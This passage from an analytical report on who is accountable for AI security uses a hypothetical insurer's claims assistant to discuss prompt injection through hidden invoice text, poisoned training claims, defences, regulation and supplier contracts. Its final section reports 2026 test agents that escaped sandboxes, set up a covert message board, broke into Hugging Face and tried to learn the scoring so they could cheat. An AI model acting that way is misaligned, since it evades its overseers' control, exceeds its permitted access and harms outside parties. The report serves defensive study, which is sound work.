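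The insurer's teams can still make the attack harder. Developers can mark the uploaded text as data, data scientists can train the model to put the developers' instructions first, and AppSec can add a filter. But a filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" will miss the endless other ways of saying it. Tests are also less conclusive, because an agent can respond differently to the same prompt. If a hidden instruction works once in a thousand tries, testers who try it 500 times have a 61 per cent chance of never seeing it work.

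David C therefore recommends limiting what the system can do with ordinary code that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. He likes a rule from an online discussion that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A customer can't order the insurer to pay a stranger, so the assistant shouldn't be able to make that payment while it reads a customer's invoice.

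Unlike the parameterised query, this remedy divides responsibility. The developers can build the restriction and the CISO's team can narrow the credential, but the assistant may then be unable to pay a new garage by itself, which is what the head of claims wanted it to do. David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. Only someone with the power to cancel the project can act on that advice.

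The contrast with ordinary software is somewhat less sharp than the example suggests. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, and David C says attacks peaked around 2010, so a complete fix did little for companies that didn't apply it. Ordinary security also includes problems with no complete fix, such as phishing, which CISOs manage partly by limiting what one deceived employee can do. Managing a lasting risk is therefore more familiar to a CISO than to a developer who expects to fix a problem and close the case.

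Official advice has since become more restrictive. The six agencies said in May 2026 that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the insurer shouldn't launch an assistant that reads medical letters and pays out money. In August the NCSC published interim advice, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, that warns against relying solely on safeguards built into the model. It recommends sandboxes, short-lived credentials and a way to halt agents immediately. For higher-risk activity, it also recommends naming who is responsible for running the agents. The NCSC is still preparing formal guidance.

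Models are also harder to patch. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to machine-learning systems with millions of users. Other code often relied on a model's outputs following a certain pattern, so engineers sometimes had to run old and new versions side by side, and known flaws stayed open for a long time. It worked better to leave the model alone and surround it with defences that could be changed quickly. The study predates today's language models, but the insurer could easily meet the same problem if a new version from its supplier worded decisions differently and confused the fraud checks.

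### How poisoned data passes from team to team

Poisoning divides responsibility among people who handle the data at different times. Suppose a fraud ring submits 200 repair claims over three years, each padded by 30 per cent, and claims handlers approve them. A data engineer later checks that no fields are empty and copies the claims into a training set. A data scientist uses the set to adapt a model, then tests it on other past claims, some from the same ring. The model's outputs match the handlers' decisions, so it scores well.

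In production, the assistant approves the ring's padded bills. The CISO's team sees nothing odd, since the payments go to approved garages and stay under the limit. Perhaps a year later, a fraud investigator uncovers the ring. No single team has everything needed to connect the fraud with the model's behaviour: the investigator's list of false claims, the engineer's record of what went into the training set, and the data scientist's ability to retrain the model without those claims and compare the results.

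Developers have reported smaller cases of this kind. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2025) analysed 753 posts about security problems from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. One user had downloaded an image dataset and found links to phishing sites in it. In another project, a model added unrequested links to its answers because somebody had processed its data poorly before training.

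Ordinary software can also pass on a hidden fault. When attackers added programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency to Ultralytics, a popular AI software package, the attack affected several projects that used it. Developers publicly shared what they had found and traced the problem to the package. A project can replace a bad package with a clean version, but the insurer would have to retrain its model.

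Digital signatures, a standard security tool, can help defend against poisoning. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, propose signing each record together with its label so that any later change can be detected. At the insurer, this would expose an employee who altered old claims in the database, but not the fraud ring, whose claims were already false when the insurer signed them.

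Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can poison data at the source, but they consider poisoning unrealistic for most organisations because it takes so much effort. That is less reassuring for an insurer, because a fraud ring gets paid for every padded claim and poisons the model with no extra effort. Only the data scientists could test whether 200 claims would be enough to change the model's decisions.

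### What a stronger model costs

Defences that make a model harder to fool often make it less accurate. Raff and colleagues give a simple formula for when this trade-off is worthwhile, assuming that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model is as accurate under attack as it is otherwise, and that all errors are equally harmful. The robust model is then the better choice if the accuracy it loses is less than the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. For example, if the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, the robust model must lose less than 0.95 percentage points, so its accuracy must be above 94.05 per cent.

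Raff and colleagues point out that different errors rarely cost the same. Suppose the assistant is 95 per cent accurate and handles 10,000 claims a month, ten of which are attacks. Misjudging an honest claim costs £25 in staff time, and a successful attack costs £500, the payment limit. A model that is more robust to attacks but one percentage point less accurate would misjudge about 100 more honest claims a month.

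| Monthly cost | Ceiling of £500 | Ceiling of £100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model: ten successful attacks | £5,000 | £1,000 |
| Robust model: 100 more honest claims misjudged | £2,500 | £2,500 |
| Robust model: attacks that still succeed (6% on average) | £300 | £60 |
| Gain or loss from the robust model | £2,200 gain | £1,560 loss |

The same defence is well worth its cost under one payment ceiling and a waste of money under the other. Whether to use it is therefore a business decision that depends on the payment ceiling, how often attacks happen and the cost of annoying honest customers, as well as on the defence's accuracy.

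The formula makes the robust model look better than it is, since no language model resists every hidden instruction. It also leaves out the extra computation needed to train a robust model, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount. They advise most companies not to build robust models. An insurer that licenses its model wouldn't train one from scratch, but it faces the same trade-off whenever it adds a filter that also rejects some legitimate invoices.

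Raff and colleagues prefer cheaper measures outside the model, such as restricting who can use it, adding human-written rules, and checking a random sample of its decisions. They make an exception for products that attackers can take apart themselves, such as an antivirus program whose machine-learning detector people reverse-engineered. For these products, they consider robust methods one of the few workable answers. The insurer keeps its assistant on its own systems, so it has less need for such methods.

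### The case for leaving it to existing teams

Most of the security problems AI developers discuss are fairly ordinary. Nguyen, Le and Babar sorted the problems and solutions in the 753 posts they studied by where they lay, and a post could contain several problems or solutions.

| Where it lay | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 |
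| Model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Software and external tools account for 84 per cent of the problems. The largest group is 325 cases of incompatible components causing crashes and instability, which many companies would treat as a reliability matter. Without that group, software and external tools still account for 80 per cent. Some model problems also had ordinary solutions. When users reported that somebody could doctor an image to deceive a model, the proposed fix was to validate the input in normal code.

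The table also lends some support to the view that securing AI is different, because developers had found one solution for every five model problems and one for every thirteen data problems. Posts also record only what developers notice and choose to discuss, and a skilfully poisoned dataset might go unnoticed for years. The counts are good evidence that existing teams have plenty to do, but they don't show which problems do the most damage.

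*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger automatic scan, covering 972,546 AI applications on public model-sharing sites. About 14 per cent used outdated libraries with known flaws that could let an attacker run code, a problem any AppSec team knows how to handle. The scanner also flagged 1,442 possible input injection flaws, 936 possible leaks of credentials and 27 backdoors. The gap between these numbers partly reflects the method, because a scanner can recognise an old library version much more easily than a model that obeys hidden text.

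Credentials are another familiar weakness. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes a safer way for agents to log in, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source programs that connect models to tools. Of these, 88 per cent needed credentials and 53 per cent relied on fixed keys, while only 8.5 per cent used OAuth, a standard method of granting limited access. Services often can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, which makes it hard to establish afterwards who authorised a payment. The CISO's team can give each agent its own short-lived credential without knowing much about machine learning.

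The best argument that securing AI is like securing other software is that engineers can build a safe system around an unreliable model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. In one design, only a model without tools reads the untrusted text, and a separate model uses the tools.

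At the insurer, the second model would read the invoice and return only an amount and a garage's registration number. Ordinary code would check that the amount is a number below the ceiling and that the garage is on the approved list. A hidden sentence about paying another account would have no effect. An attacker could still make the second model report £490 instead of £300, but printing £490 on the invoice would do the same. The design reduces a new kind of attack to ordinary fraud, which insurers have long experience of handling.

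The safer design limits what the assistant can do. If a customer's letter reasonably asks the insurer to split a payment between two garages, a person has to handle the request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limit because they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. Developers can build the safer design, but the head of claims has to agree to an assistant that does less.

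*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, quotes an anonymous participant who also places the vulnerability in the system rather than the model. The participant disputes what they call the consensus, that model developers are primarily responsible, and says it is hard to hold even ordinary software vendors responsible for flaws in their products. This is only one expert's opinion, but it fits the insurer's case, because the insurer's own staff chose what the assistant could pay for.

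### Where existing skills run out

AppSec most clearly needs help with testing. An ordinary tester may not think to argue with a model in plain English, while a data scientist who tests only the model will miss failures elsewhere. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that attackers can succeed by manipulating a workflow, a retrieved document or a call to a tool, and that fooling a model does not always compromise the system around it. Evtimov and colleagues often found flaws in the code that combined several models' outputs, and better models would not have fixed them. The insurer therefore needs AppSec and the data scientists to test the whole assistant together.

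Monitoring carries over better from other software to AI. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew the system thoroughly. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack. The CISO's team already looks for repeated failed logins, and could treat repeated attempts to pay an unapproved account in much the same way.

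"AI security is AppSec" is thus roughly right about most of the daily work, which may be why organisations mostly protect AI with tools they already own. Some training and a specialist or two in AppSec would fill many of the gaps. A separate department would have the skill but would still need the developers to change the payment tool and the head of claims to accept a lower ceiling. The insurer most lacks someone with the authority to settle questions that involve several teams, and hiring more experts won't fix that unless one of them is given that authority.

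| Task | Carries over to existing teams | New skill needed | Crosses team boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting training data | Partly: controlling who can change records | Finding records that would mislead a model | Yes: claims, fraud investigators, data science |
| Checking the model's origin | Mostly: checking files, libraries and suppliers | Testing a model for backdoors | Somewhat: AppSec, data science, GRC |
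| Limiting what the assistant may do | Mostly: credentials, ceilings and approved lists | Keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools | Yes: developers, CISO's team, claims |
| Handling hostile input | Partly: rejecting bad files and stripping hidden text | Measuring how often attacks still work, and the accuracy that defences cost | Yes: developers, data science, claims |
| Testing by attack | Partly: testing the application and its accounts | Writing attacks in plain language and judging rates of failure | Yes: AppSec, data science |
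| Monitoring | Mostly: logs and alerts | Recognising failed injections and gradual changes in decisions | Somewhat: CISO's team, developers, fraud investigators |
| Responding to an incident | Partly: cutting off credentials and recovering money | Working out whether the input, the data or the model was at fault | Yes: nearly every team |
| Accepting the remaining risk | Mostly: the risk register and a signature | Explaining a risk that nobody can fully remove | Yes: head of claims, with advice from security and data science |

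## What laws, standards and supplier contracts require

Laws limit the insurer's choice of who is accountable for the claims assistant. They place duties on the company, and some assign duties specifically to its board, an officer or an independent function. Few of these laws mention prompt injection, but several cover the assistant because it is part of the insurer's IT.

The laws that apply to a company depend on where it does business. Suppose the insurer has its head office in London, a subsidiary in Dublin and a licence to sell policies in New York.

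### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with attacks on AI more directly than most laws. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires that systems the Act classes as high-risk "shall be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change how they are used, what they produce or how well they work. The attacks it lists include poisoned training data, poisoned ready-made components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets requirements for the system but doesn't name an officer or team responsible for meeting them. An explanatory recital, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, adds that the system's provider should take the security measures. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name.

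The European Commission's *Article 17* deals more directly with accountability inside organisations. It requires providers of high-risk systems to have a documented quality management system, including "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff". The framework must cover data management, testing, risk management and incident reporting, among other subjects. Providers therefore have to write down who is responsible for what, but they can choose the people.

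Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* advises companies to use the extra time to put governance and testing in place.

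Even then, the claims assistant may fall outside both articles, because Annex III's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not payments to garages. If the assistant did count as high-risk, Article 17 would let the insurer rely largely on the governance rules it already follows under EU financial law. The insurer would still need the Act's procedures for risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents.

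The *Quality management system guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, includes an example of an accountability framework that suggests a role for each subject in Article 17. The guideline isn't legally binding.

| Subject | Who AESIA suggests could be responsible |
|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the law | Someone with legal training |
| Design and development | A member of the design team |
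| Testing | A member of the red or blue team (attackers and defenders) or of quality assurance |
| Data management and risk management | Chief data officer or the AI system's owner |
| Monitoring after launch | A member of quality assurance |
| Reporting serious incidents | Quality manager |

The CISO doesn't appear. This is probably weak evidence of AESIA's view of CISOs, because Article 17 has no separate entry for cybersecurity and AESIA covers the subject in another guide. The guide is also inconsistent about who handles risk management, which its text assigns to someone like a chief risk officer. It is firmer about testing and recommends that testers come from a different team than the designers and developers, whatever the company's size. That is a reason not to leave the insurer's development lead in charge of attacking her own product.

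A draft European standard, prEN 18286, turns Article 17 of the EU AI Act into requirements that an auditor can check. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the standard assigns responsibility to top management and defines roles throughout the organisation. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that once the EU has adopted and officially cited the standard, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

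### Companies that build the most advanced models

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models proposes, in some detail, how the handful of companies at the frontier should divide responsibility internally. Following the code is a recognised way to meet compulsory duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), those duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and enforcement followed a year later. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter assumed it would concern only about 5 to 15 companies.

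The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits companies to "defining clear responsibilities for managing the systemic risks stemming from their models". Systemic risks are large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. A company can organise itself in its own way, but the code presumes that it has done enough if it follows this arrangement:

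- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages the risks.
- The executives who run research or product development own the risks and pass parts of the work down to operational managers.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and "must not also be responsible for" research or product development.
- A head of internal audit, or someone similar, gives the board assurance that the arrangement works.

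This is the three lines model with the business side owning the risk, much as Schuett proposed for AI developers in 2022. Under the code, the board should also make sure that everyone with a responsibility has suitable staff, money, information and computing power. This addresses a problem some CISOs complain of, which is being accountable without having the resources they need. However, the code is about large-scale disasters, and a company could follow it without deciding who protects ordinary customer data, such as invoices.

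American state laws are less specific. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights and how internal governance ensures that they carry out their plans, but it doesn't specify which executive is responsible. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, also put their main duties on the developer. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a section on defining responsibilities. It is a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and it draws on the EU code and SB 53.

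None of these state laws covers the insurer, which doesn't build frontier models. They may cover its supplier, and the insurer could read the supplier's published framework before signing a contract.

### Boards under NIS2 and DORA

Two other EU laws cover ordinary companies in more detail, though neither is specifically about AI. NIS2 is a directive on cybersecurity for medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport. Member states had to apply it from 18 October 2024, and several were late. The official text on EUR-Lex requires management bodies to approve their organisation's security measures, oversee them and take training. Management bodies can also be held liable if their organisation breaks the rules on those measures.

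DLA Piper (2025) describes this as personal accountability for members of management bodies. The directive leaves the details to national law, so a director's exposure depends on the country. The training requirement is sensible, since a board that can't tell a good security plan from a bad one might approve a bad one.

The Dublin subsidiary falls under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) rather than NIS2, which doesn't list insurance among its sectors. DORA covers banks, insurers and investment firms, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. It has applied since 17 January 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022). DORA deals with risk from information and communication technology (ICT), and a claims assistant with access to a payment system creates a lot of this risk.

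The management body must "bear the ultimate responsibility for managing the financial entity's ICT risk", in the wording given by Advisera's *Article 5*. In RACI terms, the law makes the board Accountable for ICT risk as a whole, and the board remains so even if it appoints a CISO.

DORA also limits how the board can assign responsibilities below it. Except in the smallest firms, a sufficiently independent control function, separate from internal audit, must manage and oversee ICT risk. The detailed rules, reproduced at *Title II*, require security policies to specify how the firm separates duties under the three lines model or another model of internal control. The insurer's head of development therefore couldn't both build the assistant and be the only person who checks it. The firm must also provide appropriate resources, according to *DORA*, a summary by the Austrian regulator FMA.

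Below board level, DORA (full text on EUR-Lex) mostly requires the firm to assign roles. The firm has to decide in advance who does what in different kinds of incident, and it must tell its board about major incidents. Senior ICT staff must report to the board at least once a year on what they have learned from tests and real attacks. At least one person must be responsible for carrying out the communication strategy for incidents and dealing with the media. DORA does not similarly require the firm to put someone in charge of the payee check, which would have prevented the incident.

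The rule about boards is useful because directors control budgets and can settle disputes between the claims and security departments. But directors who meet every month or two won't notice that a developer has started passing hidden text to the model. They need someone accountable to them for noticing such changes, and DORA mostly lets the firm choose who that is.

### New York's CISO and Britain's senior managers

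The clearest exception is New York, whose financial regulator has required the companies it licenses, including insurers, to designate a CISO since its cybersecurity rule, Part 500, took effect in 2017. Small companies are exempt from parts of the rule. The CISO oversees and carries out the security programme, enforces the policy and reports to the board in writing at least once a year. Since November 2024, the board has also had to confirm that management has allocated enough resources for the programme.

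Each April, the company files a statement that it complied with the rule or an admission that it did not. The CISO and the highest-ranking executive both sign it. After the Sullivan and SolarWinds cases, a CISO has good reason to read such a statement carefully. Having to sign also gives the chief executive a reason to ask whether the CISO had enough staff.

In October 2024 the regulator published guidance that explained how Part 500 applies to AI, without adding new requirements. The insurer's CISO is therefore accountable for a security programme that protects the medical letters the assistant reads. Part 500 doesn't make her accountable for every commercial decision about the assistant. She has to assess the risk of letting it pay new garages automatically, but somebody else may decide that the savings justify that risk.

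Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which regulators extended to insurers in December 2018, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. One of the approved roles covers internal operations and technology, and is often held by a chief operating officer or chief information officer. A CISO who reports to that person may do most of the security work without being the senior manager.

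Of all these rules, the British regime comes closest to accountability in the strict sense, because it connects a person with an area they actually run. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that AI agents weaken this connection. Regulation assumes that people can foresee and control an activity's risks, but an agent can act unpredictably, and the companies that built it hold much of the knowledge about its weaknesses. The paper cites a 2026 review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which warns that AI may make decisions for which the regulator cannot find a responsible person.

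The problem is real but easy to exaggerate in the insurer's case. Nobody can predict every sentence that will fool the model, but the people in charge can foresee that some will, and can set the payment tool to block payments to strangers. A senior manager who ignored a written warning about this would struggle to argue that the agent was unpredictable. Reed and colleagues' argument is stronger for flaws that only the supplier could have known about.

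### What the standards add

Standards describe how to divide the work in more detail than most laws do, but they are usually voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework's Govern section calls for organisations to document roles and lines of communication clearly, and for executive leadership to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, but it doesn't specify which executive.

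NIST's newer work is more technical. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls to particular cases, such as a company running an AI agent. These documents should help the insurer make a fuller list of tasks, which it will then have to assign.

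Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. It requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority and make sure that people know about them. The company also has to allocate responsibilities between itself and its suppliers, partners and customers. For example, an auditor can check that an insurer has named its head of claims as the owner of its AI assistant and that she knows this, but the certificate wouldn't show that she was the best choice.

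The British government's voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security, published in January 2025, is clearer about who does what. ETSI, a European standards body, has since turned it into a standard, EN 304 223. Both divide most duties among three parties. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it in their own infrastructure, and data custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it.

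The code's roles are meant for whole businesses, and the insurer fills all three because it adapted the model, runs the assistant and holds the past claims. It could still assign the same roles internally, with the development and data science leads as developers, the head of claims as system operator and whoever controls the claims database as data custodian. Having a data custodian is valuable because the padded claims passed through several teams and nobody was responsible for their integrity.

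The code requires developers to tell the system operator about any threat they find and can't resolve, which would have helped with the doctored invoice. At the insurer, the development lead would have had to tell the head of claims that the model might obey hidden text. She could then have insisted on a human check before the launch.

### Shared-responsibility tables

Cloud companies have long published tables showing which security tasks they perform and which they leave to customers. For ordinary cloud computing, the supplier secures the buildings and machines, and the customer secures its own accounts, settings and data. Several organisations have applied the same approach to AI.

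Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI has three layers: the platform that runs the AI model, the application built around it, and the way people use it. A customer that buys a finished assistant leaves much of the first two layers to Microsoft, while one that builds its own application on a rented model takes on more of the application layer. In either case, the customer is largely responsible for how its staff use the product. Google's Secure AI Framework sorts security measures by who should apply them, which can be the company that creates a model, the company that uses it, or both.

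The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, from July 2025, is the most detailed of the three. It divides 243 controls among cloud providers, model providers, companies that supply the services connecting models to applications, application providers and customers. The long list makes the insurer less likely to overlook a task, but it takes time to read, so a small company might do better to begin with Microsoft's three layers.

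These tables share a weakness with CoSAI's framework because both divide the work by company and treat the customer as one party. A cell marked "customer" could mean the CISO, the data scientists or the head of claims, and each could assume it means someone else. A cell marked "shared" is worse, because it leaves the division of work unclear both between the companies and within each one.

A table of responsibilities is binding only if the contract includes it. Suppliers draw up their own tables and have an interest in assigning themselves few responsibilities. Outsiders can rarely check what a supplier has promised. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* found links among about 9,700 organisations in public documents, but its data doesn't include private deals.

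### The insurer and its supplier

This illustrative table shows how a typical contract for the insurer's rented model might divide the work. A large customer could negotiate better terms.

| Problem | What the supplier covers | What stays with the insurer | What neither clearly takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody breaks into the cloud service | Data centres and separation between customers | Its own accounts, keys and settings | A key that leaks through another company's connecting software |
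| Somebody has tampered with the model | Protecting the model it delivers | Choosing the supplier and approving the version | A backdoor the supplier unknowingly took in with its training data |
| Fraudsters have padded past claims | Nothing | Checking the claims before using them | Whether adapting the model weakened its original safety training |
| An invoice contains hidden instructions | Making the model generally harder to fool | Removing hidden text and checking the payee | Instructions that get past the measures on both sides |
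| A new version behaves differently | Notice, if the contract promises it | Testing the assistant again | Losses before the tests are finished, if updates are automatic |
| The assistant pays a stranger | Its own records and a fix to the model | Stopping the assistant and telling customers and regulators | Finding out whether the prompt, the data or the model was at fault |

The risks in the last column are the dangerous ones. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a customer may not know about them: suppliers keep information confidential, suppliers may not know that they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' products work together. The hidden invoice is an example of the third, because neither the model nor the payment system would have paid anybody on its own.

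*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI supply chains lack features that make faults easier to isolate and correct in ordinary supply chains. The paper distinguishes four responses to harm, which make a useful checklist for a contract. If a new version of the model started obeying hidden text, recourse would mean stopping the harm, for example by letting the insurer return to the old version within an hour. Repair would mean correcting the model, and reparation would mean paying for the damage. Prevention would mean warning the insurer two weeks before an update, so that it could run its 500 test invoices first.

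Compensation from the supplier is likely to fall short of the insurer's losses. Suppose the insurer pays £240,000 a year for the model and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. If the new version makes 1,000 wrong payments of £500 each before anybody notices, the insurer loses £500,000 and has to bear £260,000 of that even if the supplier accepts the blame. It may recover nothing if the supplier never promised in the contract that the model would resist hidden instructions. Preventing such errors and being able to return quickly to the old version are probably worth more to the insurer than a higher liability limit.

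Under DORA, a financial firm that uses an outside ICT supplier remains fully responsible for following the law, regardless of its contract with the supplier. The contract must also include certain terms, such as a duty on the supplier to help when an incident involves its service, at no extra cost or at a price agreed beforehand. NIS2 requires the organisations it covers to consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier. Reed and colleagues want regulation to reach further up the supply chain but would keep the regulated company primarily responsible. Microsoft funds the project behind their paper, but its interest hardly explains their advice, which could give suppliers like Microsoft new duties.

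The insurer should therefore treat everything in the last column as its own responsibility and name a person for each entry. Its lawyers and buyers can negotiate the contract, but they won't know that the right to an old version matters unless the development lead tells them. The CISO should see the draft before anyone signs it. Once it is signed, the head of claims should get a list of what the supplier has not promised, because she will be running the assistant without those promises.

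### Where the rules stop

The rules that name somebody differ in how far down the organisation they reach.

| Rule | Whom it names | Applies from | Covers the insurer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 15 and 17 | The provider, which must divide duties among managers and staff | December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably not for this assistant |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Suggested executives for each duty | Voluntary; underlying duties from August 2025 | No, but perhaps its supplier |
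| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | The developer | January 2026 (California), January 2027 (New York and Illinois) | No, but perhaps its supplier |
| NIS2 | The management body | October 2024, through national law | No |
| DORA | The management body, with an independent control function | January 2025 | Yes, in Dublin |
| Part 500 | The CISO, with the chief executive and board | 2017, with newer duties from 2024 | Yes, in New York |
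| British senior managers regime | The senior manager for each area | December 2018 for insurers | Yes, in London |

By law, the insurer's Dublin board is ultimately responsible for ICT risk, the company needs a CISO to meet New York's rules, and the people who check the assistant must be independent of those who build it. The insurer therefore couldn't make a junior developer answerable for everything, or let the head of claims accept any risk she liked without challenge.

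For most of the eight tasks, laws, standards and supplier contracts don't determine whether the CISO, the builders or the business owner is accountable. The head of claims or the chief operating officer could sign for the remaining risk, within limits set by the board. The data science lead or a new data custodian could answer for the training data. Any of these arrangements could satisfy the regulators if the person had enough authority and the insurer had documented the decision.

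The three regimes can also make different people accountable for the same AI tool. In New York the CISO signs the annual filing, in London a senior manager answers for technology, and in Dublin the board has ultimate responsibility. If the insurer uses the same payment tool in all three places, all of them could face questions about a single fault. The insurer would have to decide which of them can order the tool switched off in every country, and tell the other two.

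## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about divided responsibility

In 2026 several AI laboratories lost control of agents they were testing. Their accounts record when particular people learned something and whether they acted on it, which surveys can't do. Each incident raises five questions about accountability: who ran the system, who owned the control that failed, who noticed, who told outsiders, and who answered for the result.

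### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. AI agents had to break into practice programs and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. It relied instead on sandboxes to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

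Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Agents stuck on them discovered that they could leave each other messages and reach the internet through a shared service that supplied software packages. They then broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

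Nobody told the agents to get into Hugging Face's production systems, but people had decided what the agents could reach and when to stop a run. OpenAI's technical report shows that staff noticed trouble three times before the agents got in on 11 July.

| Date | Who noticed what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the board |
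| 27 June | On-call responders traced suspicious network activity to the test and to the message board | They advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found an administrator-level break-in to the package service | They took it offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
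| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July |

The responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders in charge of incident response still did not. So information failed to get through within incident response, as well as between research and security. A company could make its CISO accountable for all of AI security and still have the same failure.

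OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" against the need to stop, so it is unclear who decided. If the staff could only advise, they needed more authority; otherwise, they needed a better rule for when to stop the run. Their judgement may have seemed more reasonable then than it does now, because network scanning during a hacking test isn't obviously an emergency. Judging it fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

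On 5 July, responders treated the problem as a break-in to one service. They closed the known route and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the agents' message board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) had failed as much as security had. That makes ownership harder to settle, because a security team can see such behaviour as a training problem while the people who train the model see it as a containment problem.

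### Who can stop a run at OpenAI

OpenAI's documents describe several layers of responsibility. Researchers train models and run tests. Security staff watch the infrastructure and respond to incidents, with help from alignment and safety specialists if a model misbehaves. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of safety leaders from different departments, assesses whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides independent oversight and also oversaw the review of this incident, according to OpenAI's first disclosure (2026).

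This arrangement resembles the three lines model, and OpenAI had plenty of formal oversight. But an advisory group and a board committee are badly placed to catch a single alert on a Saturday in June. Catching it depended on who was on call, what that person knew and whether they could stop the run.

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. The procedure will set out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who decides whether to pause a run, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders or approve a restart. The published plan lists these decisions without assigning each one to a specific role. Treating the restart as a separate decision is sensible, since in July the tests resumed before the leaders in charge understood what the agents had been doing.

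OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the most concrete change, a time limit for responding to the most severe alerts. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The responders of 27 June had confirmed that the agents were misusing the package service, so under the new rule they would have been expected to pause the test, provided that OpenAI counted the alert among the most severe.

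The technical report gives the duty to pause to the safety, security and research teams together, so each could wait for another to act, as the insurer's departments did with the doctored invoice. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds, but this would not settle a disagreement between a researcher who wants to finish and a security engineer who wants to stop.

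OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of the text in which models reason about their next steps. Before the incident, this monitoring covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that existing monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

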